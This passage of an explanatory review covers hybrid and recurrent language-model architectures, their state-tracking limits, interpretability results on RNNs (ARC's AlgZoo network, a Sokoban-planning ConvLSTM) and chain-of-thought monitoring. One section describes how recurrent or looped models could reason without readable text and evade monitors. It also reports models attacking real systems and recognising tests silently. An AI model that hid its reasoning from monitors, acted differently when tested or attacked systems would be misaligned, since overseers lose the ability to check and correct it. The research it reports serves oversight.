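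Olmo Hybrid's reported gain of 14.1 points over Olmo 3 at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of how well models handle long texts, also has two causes. When both models used the same method to extend the length of text they can handle, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9 and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. The other 8.1 points came from a different method used only on the hybrid.

Comparisons between commercial models are less informative about recurrence because several things change at once. *Qwen3-Next employs hybrid attention for long context inputs* reports more than ten times faster inference on texts of over 32,000 tokens, but the model also activates only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters per token. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), Qwen3.8-Flash-Next beat the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 on eight of fourteen benchmarks with about one-ninth of the training computation. Both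 models have the same ratio of recurrent to attention layers, so the ratio cannot explain the gain. Constantin's *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026) presented Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as a preview of Qwen4. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that Alibaba released the weights of a Qwen4 model on December 4.

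In models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, AliceAI's developers isolated the effect of replacing Gated DeltaNet with Kimi Delta Attention, which lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. Hybrids can compete with the strongest models. Kimi K3, a hybrid, ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at its release and first among open models, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*.

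### What a linear recurrence cannot track

A linear update has a cost, which the streaming parity task makes clear. A simple RNN can learn to report whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A linear recurrence can do it too, with a state that starts at 1:

h_t = (1 − 2x_t) h_(t−1)

Each 1 multiplies the state by −1, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. For the digits 1, 0, 1, 1, the state is −1, −1, 1, −1, and the final −1 means that the number of 1s is odd.

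Mamba cannot track whether the number of 1s in a sequence is even or odd because its multipliers lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the update for each 1 is h_t = 0.5h_(t−1) + 1. A run of 1s gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2. Eventually the steps become smaller than the computer's rounding error, so the state is the same after an even number of 1s as after an odd number. With a multiplier of exactly 1, the state would be a count of the 1s, but the count would grow until it no longer fit in the available digits.

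Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, prove that this limit applies to every linear recurrent network of fixed depth and precision whose matrices A_t have only zero or positive eigenvalues. That includes DeltaNet, whose matrices are not diagonal. A negative multiplier overcomes the limit only if it also depends on the input, as *Parity Requires Unified Input Dependence and Negative Eigenvalues in SSMs* (2025) points out. A constant −1 would flip the state on 0s as well as 1s.

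The remedy is simple. In DeltaNet, Grazzi and colleagues replaced β_t with 2β_t, which extends the range of eigenvalues from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 1. They made a similar change to Mamba. They trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on 40 to 256. The scores are the best of three runs, where 0 means guessing and 1 is perfect:

| Network | Parity | Modular arithmetic without brackets |
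|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| sLSTM (nonlinear) | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Mamba, original | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Mamba, extended | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet, original | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet, extended | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Mamba gains little on modular arithmetic because repeated multiplication by a real number can at most make the state alternate between two values, while counting modulo 3 needs something like a rotation by 120°. DeltaNet can build a rotation from two reflections.

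Keeping track of several objects is harder than parity. If Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each hold a coin and repeatedly trade, a reader has to apply the trades one after another to know who ends up with which coin. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proved that Mamba, its predecessor S4 and transformers cannot do this for sequences of every length. The proof assumes a widely believed but unproven conjecture that shallow parallel circuits cannot solve such problems. In experiments, a simple RNN needed one layer at every length tested, while transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew.

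DeltaNet with the extended range can perform a swap exactly. With the key (1, −1)/√2, the matrix I − 2kkᵀ turns the state (1, 0) into (0, 1). The original version can reach only I − kkᵀ, which gives (0.5, 0.5) and loses the information about which object was where. In Grazzi and colleagues' tests with swaps of five objects, one layer with the extended range learned the task fully, while five layers of the original version hardly worked beyond the training length.

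Text does not always state changes clearly, and this uncertainty increases the memory needed to track them. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) notes that a state with n − 1 dimensions is enough to follow known permutations of n objects, but listing the probability of every arrangement takes n! numbers. For five objects, that is 120 numbers instead of 4.

Olmo Hybrid uses the extended range, but Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear (a predecessor of Kimi K3) do not, according to the paper *Olmo Hybrid*. Grazzi and colleagues found that extending the range made general language modelling slightly worse during training but improved DeltaNet's predictions on code and mathematics. A model can also avoid the limit by writing the running result into its text and reading it back.

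### Whether transformer tools still work

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, applied three inspection methods to Mamba and to older versions of RWKV.

The first was steering, in which the researchers averaged a layer's activations over answers that showed a certain behaviour, subtracted the average over answers that did not, and added the difference to the activations while the model ran. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. Steering had little effect on flattery or refusals in either model. An RNN can also be steered through its recurrent state. Adding a "French minus English" vector to RWKV's state once, just before the answer, made it write a story in French. Steering both the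 state and the activations usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but smaller than the sum of their separate effects.

The tuned lens, which trains a small linear map for each layer to predict the next word from that layer's activations, also worked. Its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. In Mamba's first layers, it mostly returned the current word, probably because Mamba uses the same table of vectors for input and output words.

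In the third test, the researchers trained models to answer incorrectly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They trained linear probes on easy questions without "Bob" and tested them on hard questions with it. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a true statement above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. Three standard probes averaged 0.72 to 0.78 on Mamba and 0.66 to 0.75 on BTLM. So a probe can often recover the right answer when the model gives a wrong one.

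The averages hide large differences between tasks. One probe on Mamba scored 0.97 for text sentiment and 0.46 for modular addition. The model itself scored only 0.59 on hard modular additions that it was supposed to answer correctly, so it probably had little knowledge for a probe to find.

These tools work on both architectures partly because they read the vectors passed between layers, which both have. The study examined the recurrent state itself only through steering, and it did not trace any circuits. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) goes further for hybrid models, finding that the recurrent layers help build the query that the attention layers use to look up earlier text. The pattern held for both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, though larger models spread the work over several blocks. Attention weights in a hybrid can therefore show which earlier token the model used, but the reason it chose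 that token may lie in the recurrent layers.

Researchers can now also load Qwen3.5 into TransformerLens, a standard inspection library, using its *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_5 module*. The module has to treat attention as optional because three of every four layers in Qwen3.5 have none.

### Reasoning without readable text

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other models can read these steps for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. Kimi K3 and similar hybrids still reason in text, so recurrent layers alone do not remove this safeguard.

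The safeguard depends on a limit on how much information can return from a model's last layer to its first. In an ordinary transformer or hybrid, a result computed in the last layer can return only through the token the model writes. Kimi K3 chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 160,000, so a token can convey about 17 bits. Its activation vectors each have 7,168 numbers, or about 115,000 bits at 16 bits per number. A model that fed such a vector back to its first layer could carry far more information from step to step without expressing it in words.

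Researchers are building language models that feed the final vector back as the next input in place of a token. They are also building looped models, which run the same block of layers several times before producing each token. A block of 4 layers repeated 32 times performs 128 layers of computation for each token.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) cites evidence on both sides. Emmons and colleagues found in 2025 that models struggle to evade a monitor when they need the chain of thought to solve the task. This is reassuring about ordinary models, but it also suggests why loops are a concern, since a model that can do more work internally needs less text. A post from September 2026 reports that monitoring was less robust for deep recurrent models than for ordinary ones in one setting. State-tracking layers could have a similar but milder effect. *Provably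 Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) proves that hybrids can solve certain problems with less written reasoning than transformers.

It is less clear how much hidden reasoning looped models do. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) write in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* that little is known about whether the repeated passes improve a model's abilities. They examined eight looped models with five inspection methods and consider the main difference between them to be how the prompt reaches the loop. In some models, such as Ouro, the looped state has to carry the prompt from one pass to the next, while in others, such as Huginn, the loop receives the prompt again on every pass. The second design has a constant input, which a search for fixed points requires.

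Probes could partly replace reading the text, but they are a weaker safeguard. A score of 0.75, typical of Paulo and colleagues' probes on Mamba, means the probe ranks the false statement above the true one in one of every four pairs. A researcher also has to decide in advance what to probe for, while someone reading a chain of thought may notice a problem nobody expected.

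## A 432-parameter recurrent network that resists full explanation

Researchers have tried and failed to completely explain an RNN with 432 parameters. Kimi K3 has about six billion times as many. The RNN belongs to *AlgZoo*, a collection of RNNs and transformers that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, published in January 2026. The networks have 8 to 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks with numbers. The largest one that the centre believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and the 432-parameter RNN is the next largest it has put substantial effort into.

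### Naming the second-largest number

The networks that the centre has studied longest read a sequence of n numbers and name the position of the second-largest. For 0.3, 1.2, −0.5, the answer is the first position. Each network is a simple RNN with d ReLU units and no biases:

h_t = ReLU(W h_(t−1) + U x_t), with h_0 = 0
y = V h_n

The output y contains one score, called a logit, for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest logit. U contains d weights, W contains d² and V contains nd. A network with d = 2 units for n = 2 numbers therefore has 10 parameters, and one with d = 16 and n = 10 has 432. Each test sequence consists of numbers drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

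With two numbers, the second-largest is simply the smaller one. The centre built a network by hand that always finds it:

U = (1, −1)
W has the rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1)
V has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

If the inputs are 3 and 5, the weighted sums after the 3 are (3, −3), and ReLU makes the state (3, 0). W then turns this state into (−3, 3), and the 5 adds (5, −5). The sums are (2, −2), and ReLU makes the state (2, 0). The logits are (2, −2), so the network picks the first position, where the 3 was. If the inputs are 5 and 3, the state is (5, 0) and then (0, 2). The logits are (−2, 2), so the network picks the second position.

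The final state is always (ReLU(x₂ − x₁), ReLU(x₁ − x₂)), even for negative numbers, so the logits are x₂ − x₁ and x₁ − x₂. The first logit is higher exactly when x₁ is smaller than x₂.

### Proving that the trained version works

The trained 10-parameter network has less tidy weights, but the centre could still prove that it is almost always right. The first step is to rescale each ReLU unit by dividing all the weights into it by a positive number and multiplying all the weights out of it by the same number, which leaves the output unchanged. After rescaling, U is again (1, −1). The two weights in W that connect a unit to itself lie between −1 and 0, and the other two are at least 1.

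Let Δ be the second logit minus the first. It should be negative when x₂ is larger and positive when x₁ is larger. If we plot each pair of inputs as a point in a plane, the weights divide the plane into six wedges that meet at the origin. Within a wedge, the same ReLUs are on, so the network computes a fixed weighted sum:

Δ = a₁x₁ − a₂x₂, where a₁ and a₂ are positive

In four of the wedges, knowing which coefficient is larger is enough to prove the answer correct. For example, in the wedge where both inputs are positive and x₂ is well above x₁, a₂ is also larger than a₁, so a₂x₂ is larger than a₁x₁ and Δ is negative, as it should be.

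In the other two wedges, which contain the line x₁ = x₂, a₁ and a₂ agree to within about one part in 2,048. If a₁ is larger by that much, Δ changes sign at x₂ = 1.0005x₁ instead of x₂ = x₁, and the network misjudges the pairs in between. These pairs span an angle of 1/4,096 of a radian in each wedge. Since a Gaussian pair is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, the error rate is 1/2,048 divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate is very close to this.

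### What counts as an explanation

The centre treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of its performance that is deduced from its structure. Running the network on random sequences and counting correct answers also gives an estimate, but this does not count as an explanation because it generalizes from a sample. Training minimized the cross-entropy loss, but the centre measures performance by accuracy in these examples because the two are closely related.

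Winer (2026) admits in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC has no clear definition of a "mechanistic" estimate. Its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen, even inside the network. For example, a correlation between two units on 100 samples does not justify assuming that they are correlated in general.

A deductive estimate can also be poor. For example, one could guess, without looking at the weights, that a network choosing among ten positions is right 10% of the time. The centre therefore judges estimates in two ways.

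A deductive method for estimating the network's accuracy has to get at least as close as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. With N test sequences and a true accuracy of p, sampling has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/N). The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time, so 1,000 sequences give a typical error of about 0.7 percentage points. Running them takes about 2.9 million multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly. The deductive method has to meet this standard on average over many versions of the network, such as copies with noise added to the weights, because a single estimate could be right by luck.

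In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) conjectured that such a method always exists, and called this the matching sampling principle. The method may need advice, such as information about how training arrived at the weights. For the 10-parameter network, the six wedges give the accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000 after a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of sequences.

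**Surprise accounting.** This method, which the Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes, measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of surprise, so one coin landing heads carries 1 bit and ten in a row carry 10. The total includes every check in the explanation that could have come out otherwise, plus any surprise that remains about the accuracy itself. For the 10-parameter network, the count is:

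| Step | Bits |
|---|---|
| Rescale the units | 0 |
| Check the signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Check whether each of the 4 weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Deduce the form of the six wedges | 0 |
| Check which coefficient is larger in four wedges | 4 |
| Check that the coefficients agree to one part in 2¹¹ in two wedges | 22 |
| Surprise left over | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

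The centre counts a network as fully understood if this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimization used to select its weights. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, would use 10 bits. Training makes some coincidences likely because it selects weights that work. If an explanation relies on many more coincidences than this selection can account for, some of them probably have a cause that the explanation has left out.

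The centre considers 40 bits a plausible match for the optimization, since training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal, but it has not measured the optimization separately. The only firm limit is the size of the weights, which is 320 bits at 32 bits per weight. The count also assumes that each sign was equally likely beforehand to be positive or negative. Surprise accounting can therefore help rule out an explanation that needs thousands of bits, but it is less decisive about one that needs 40 or 60.

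### From 10 parameters to 32

Checking every region soon becomes impractical. The 10-parameter network applies ReLU four times per sequence and has six regions. The 432-parameter network applies it 160 times, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Explaining the network by checking each region would take far more bits than the weights contain and far more computation than sampling.

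The 32-parameter network has four units, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. The centre used approximate symmetries in the weights to cover several regions with one calculation, which reduced the number of checks. Its two estimates of the accuracy used different amounts of computation and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The centre is less sure that it fully understands this network than it is for the smaller one. However, the analysis showed how to build a better version by hand, which is 99.99% accurate.

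### A running maximum in two units

For the 432-parameter network, the centre looked for features in the hidden state instead. After rescaling, units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. With the weights rounded to whole numbers, and with u₂ and u₄ for the two activations, they compute:

u₂(t) = ReLU(u₂(t−1) + u₄(t−1))
u₄(t) = ReLU(x_t − u₂(t−1) − u₄(t−1))

Let M_t be the sum of the two activations at step t. Neither can be negative, so u₂(t) is just M_(t−1), the previous sum. Unit 4 outputs the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it does not. Adding the two gives

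M_t = M_(t−1) + ReLU(x_t − M_(t−1)) = max(M_(t−1), x_t)

M_t is therefore the largest number so far, or zero if all of them were negative. The network splits this running maximum between two units, with unit 2 holding the value from one step earlier and unit 4 holding the latest increase.

Units 6, 7 and 1 build on this pair:

u₆(t) = ReLU(u₂(t−1) − x_t)
u₇(t) = ReLU(u₂(t−1) + u₄(t−1) − x_t)
u₁(t) = ReLU(u₂(t−1) + u₄(t−1) + u₆(t−1) − u₇(t−1) − x_t)

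Unit 7 gives the distance from the newest number up to the running maximum. Unit 6 does the same but uses u₂(t−1), which is M_(t−2), so it ignores the number just before the newest one. The centre calls this a leave-one-out maximum. Since ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b,

u₆(t) = max(M_(t−2), x_t) − x_t

Unit 1 leaves out the number two steps before the newest. In its formula, the first two terms add up to M_(t−1). The difference between units 6 and 7 replaces this with max(M_(t−3), x_(t−1)), the maximum without x_(t−2). For the sequence 2, 5, 4, 3, the five units take these values:

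| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Adding the newest number, 3, to the last row gives 5 for unit 6, 5 for unit 7 and 4 for unit 1. Leaving out the 4 does not change the maximum, but leaving out the 5 lowers it to 4, the second-largest number.

The centre extended this idea into a handmade network with 22 hidden units that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. Its features treat negative numbers as zero, so they cannot identify the second-largest number if fewer than two are positive. About 1.1% of random sequences have fewer than two positive numbers, which may account for most of the errors.

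### What remains unexplained

Like the curve detectors that researchers wrote by hand for InceptionV1, the handmade network shows that an idea is sufficient for the task. But it has more units and higher accuracy than the trained network, so the trained network must work at least partly differently. The centre could not match most of the trained units to handmade ones.

The five units above were the easiest because most of their incoming weights are close to zero. Most of the other 11 have dense connections, so no small group can be analysed separately. The formulas for the five are only approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complex units, which take their inputs from the simpler ones. Deducing an accuracy of 95.3% would require knowing how often such errors change the answer. The centre expects a solution to combine features like the running maximum with the regions and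 symmetries that worked for the smaller networks, mostly through an algorithm rather than by hand.

The centre has challenged other researchers to produce a deductive estimate for this network that matches sampling. Martin Keane, who responded to the post, found that switching off nearly any unit greatly reduced accuracy, so the network seems to use all 16. When Keane set all the inputs except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%.

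On these simpler sequences, the hidden state follows a spiral, and the output weights convert its angle into a position. An offset about a quarter of the size distinguishes sequences where the largest number comes first from those where the second-largest does. Keane also worked out which ReLUs are on at each step, so the network can be treated as linear for a given pair of positions. The steps after the second of the two numbers then reduce to a single matrix, whose largest eigenvalue has a magnitude between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number comes first and between 1.37 and 2.91 when it comes last.

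This is the most complete account of how the network finds a position, but it does not meet the challenge. Keane found many of the patterns by running the network, not by deducing them from the weights. The network also makes no mistakes on sequences with only two nonzero numbers, so studying those sequences cannot explain why it fails on 4.7% of ordinary ones. Another reader closely fitted the recurrent inputs of four units using the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. That reader had not worked out how the weights produce this pattern or how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

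No solution to the challenge seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but exact results exist for smaller networks. *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs* (2026) uses symmetries to write down exact weights for logical operations in hidden states of three and four dimensions. The weights for a minimal adder with two dimensions came from training.

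### Wide networks with random weights

The centre has since made progress on untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied fully connected layered networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They aimed to estimate a network's average output without running it.

A single unit shows how this is possible. If a ReLU unit has weights of 3 and 4 and two independent standard Gaussian inputs, its weighted sum is also Gaussian, with a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5. The unit's average activation is exactly 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. An estimate from 100 samples would typically be off by 0.29.

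In deeper layers the sums are no longer exactly Gaussian. The algorithm therefore describes each layer's activations by their averages, covariances (which measure how pairs of units vary together) and higher-order cumulants (which measure departures from a Gaussian distribution). It updates these numbers layer by layer until it reaches the output.

Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed depth and large enough width, their best version reaches a given error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling.

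The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, which would usually include no such event.

Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be handling the changes that training makes, which he expects to be much harder. The result does not cover the 432-parameter RNN, which is trained, has only 16 units, and unrolls into ten layers that share the same recurrent weights. Wu and colleagues list narrow, very deep and trained networks as open problems.

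### Whether the standard is too strict

Many researchers now aim for less than a complete explanation. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could help solve directly, measuring its progress with empirical tests. The Alignment Research Center released AlgZoo partly in response to the debate over this shift. It argues that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks, compared with partly understanding extremely complex ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely should be able to explain these networks first.

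Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move to DeepMind's. For years it mainly worked towards a full account of how networks compute. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have misbehaved, for example by attacking real computer systems, and investigators want to know why. Another is that models' written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to how they reach their answers. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly.

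Partial tools already help with such work. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to turn an activation vector into a text description and another to rebuild the vector from the text. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions helped auditors find cases where the model treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers had to check these findings with other methods because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions. The descriptions were useful to the auditors even though they explain nothing by the centre's standard, since nobody can deduce the model's performance from them.

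A more basic objection to the standard is that it requires a difficult calculation as well as understanding. Someone could know exactly what all 16 units compute and still have no quick way to work out how often ten random numbers lead to a wrong answer. Failing to beat sampling therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is missing, although in this case the explanation is clearly incomplete, because the roles of most of the units are unknown.

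The standard does not require an explanation that a person can follow. An algorithm that produced accurate estimates from millions of unlabelled quantities would meet it. The centre accepts this and doubts that "interpretability" is the right word for its approach.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Cammarata is much more optimistic that people can understand individual units. He argues that researchers misread InceptionV1's unit for cat faces and car fronts as evidence of superposition, and that most units are now understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. He reports that with later improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the units in an image network's last layer are easy to interpret. If he is right, naming units is a smaller obstacle than many feared. But much can remain unexplained after that step, since even approximate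 formulas for five of the AlgZoo network's units are not enough to calculate its accuracy.

The standard should be as strict as its purpose requires. An auditor who wants to know why a model behaved badly can use a partial explanation and check it against that behaviour. The centre wants to estimate how likely a model is to fail catastrophically, even if no test has produced such a failure. Winer describes a plan to train models against that estimate until the probability is acceptably low. A partial explanation is a poor basis for the estimate, because the failure may depend on the unexplained part of the network.

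## A convolutional LSTM that plans moves in Sokoban

Researchers have had more success explaining a network about 3,000 times the size of the 432-parameter RNN, although they aimed for a less complete explanation. The network combines convolution with an LSTM and plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Researchers can read from its hidden state where it will push each box, often dozens of moves in advance, and they have worked out from its weights roughly how it finds the route.

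The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes on a 10×10 board whose outer squares are walls.

### An LSTM on every square

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Convolutional LSTM Network*, designed the convolutional LSTM to forecast rain from radar maps. It replaces the matrix products in an LSTM's gates with convolutions. In its simplest form, the input gate becomes

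i_t = σ(W_i ∗ h_(t−1) + U_i ∗ x_t + b_i)

where ∗ stands for convolution. The other gates change in the same way, and the cell state still updates element by element. Each square of the grid now has its own hidden state and cell state, and all squares share the same weights. With 3×3 kernels, a square's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours.

This saves a lot of weights. On a 10×10 board with 32 channels, the hidden state has 3,200 numbers. An ordinary LSTM would need about 10 million recurrent weights for each gate, while a 3×3 convolution needs 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216.

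Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) built the Sokoban player from such layers in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* and called the design the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It runs a stack of layers several times before each move, with the same weights each time, and each run is called a tick. The version that later researchers studied has three layers and three ticks, or nine layers of computation per move. A 3×3 kernel carries information only one square at a time, so nine layers can carry it up to nine squares. A shortcut also sends a summary of each channel to every square on the board.

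The network learned by reinforcement learning, which makes moves more likely if they lead to higher rewards. Solving a level earns a large reward, placing a box on a target earns a small one, and every move incurs a small penalty. The training was "model-free", meaning that the designers gave the network no simulator of the game for trying out moves. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. A ResNet solved 96%, and a stack of ordinary LSTMs with the same number of layers and ticks solved 74%, so recurrence alone was not enough to match the network's performance.

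### Extra computation before the first move

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. One sign was that the network solved more levels if it could update its hidden state several times before moving. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a new copy and found the same effect. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, list the share of levels it solved with and without a six-step wait:

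| Difficulty | No wait | Six-step wait |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Medium | 76.6% | 81.3% |
| Hard | 42.8% | 49.7% |

The network solved some levels only with the wait. Without the wait on those levels, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which can block the path of the other boxes.

The network also sometimes walks in a small loop without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most loops begin within the first five moves. In the 2024 study, making the network wait six steps removed about 75% of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with a wait of the same length, the network made the same moves as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The loops therefore seem mainly to give the network more time to compute.

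### Reading and editing the plan

Behaviour alone cannot show what the network does with this time. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on another copy of the network. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict that this would never happen. Each probe's only input was the 32 cell-state values at that square in one layer.

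The scores below average the F1 score over the five possible answers. F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. The baseline probe saw the contents of the square instead of the network's activations:

| Prediction | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
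| Box's direction | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |

Giving the probes a 3×3 patch raised these scores by at most 0.08 but raised the baselines by about 0.25. Most of the information about a square's future is therefore stored at that square.

The predictions form routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop from tick to tick. Some grew forwards from a box, others backwards from a target, and several could grow at once. The network also revised them. In one level, the first route led a box down a corridor, where the box would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, the network replaced this route with a longer one that avoided the corridor. These are selected examples, mostly from levels designed to make the plans easy to see, but the probes' average scores also rose over 15 extra ticks in 1,000 games.

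To test whether the plans control behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Normally the agent chose the short one. The researchers added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector where the long route began. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route:

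| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar length worked surprisingly often, so part of the effect may come simply from disturbing the short route. The probe vectors still did much better.

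The 2024 study included a stricter test on hard levels that were not designed for the experiment. Editing the plan at a box's current square sent the box in the chosen direction in 49.3% of cases. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any success, the rate was 82.5%. Many failures occurred where the new direction would have trapped the box, so the rest of the network can apparently override an edit. Editing the agent's direction worked in only 7.1% of cases, or 20.7% when success in any of the three directions counted.

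### Channels that store directions

A probe can combine many channels, but Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2025 that single channels already store the plan. They inspected all 96 channels by hand:

| Group | Channels | What the activation at a square marks |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
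| Combined | 29 | A mixture of two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

They call the first three groups path channels. They tested these channels by erasing their stored values at each step while letting the network recompute them from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels this way lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not explain the difference.

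Directly editing the box channels changed the agent's next move as intended 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than editing with the earlier probe. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the probe also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and others cover the moves from 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel represents the second push until the first is finished, and then a short-term channel represents it.

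### One plan on a small board

Suppose a box on open floor has to move two squares down and two to the right. It starts at row 1, column 1, written (1,1), and the target is at (3,3). Going down first and going right first are equally short. In simplified form, the plan develops like this:

| Stage | "Down" is active at | "Right" is active at |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the box and the target | (1,1), (2,3) | (1,1), (3,2) |
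| Extend the paths | (1,1), (2,1), (1,3), (2,3) | (1,1), (1,2), (3,1), (3,2) |
| Choose at the box | (1,1), (2,1), (1,3), (2,3) | (1,2), (3,1), (3,2) |
| Remove the losing path | (1,1), (2,1) | (3,1), (3,2) |

The first convolutions read the board and activate directions next to boxes and targets. Recurrent kernels then extend each path one square at a time. In a "right" channel, a positive weight on the left-hand neighbour extends the path forwards, because a box pushed right arrives one square further right. A positive weight on the right-hand neighbour extends it backwards from the target. Other kernels handle turns. For example, "down" at (2,1) supports "right" at (3,1), where the box would arrive. The weights for turns are smaller, so paths tend to continue straight.

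At (1,1), "down" and "right" are now both active, and the kernels between them have negative weights, so each suppresses the other. Suppose both activations start at 1 and change as follows at every tick:

down ← ReLU(1.2 × down − 0.5 × right)
right ← ReLU(1.1 × right − 0.5 × down)

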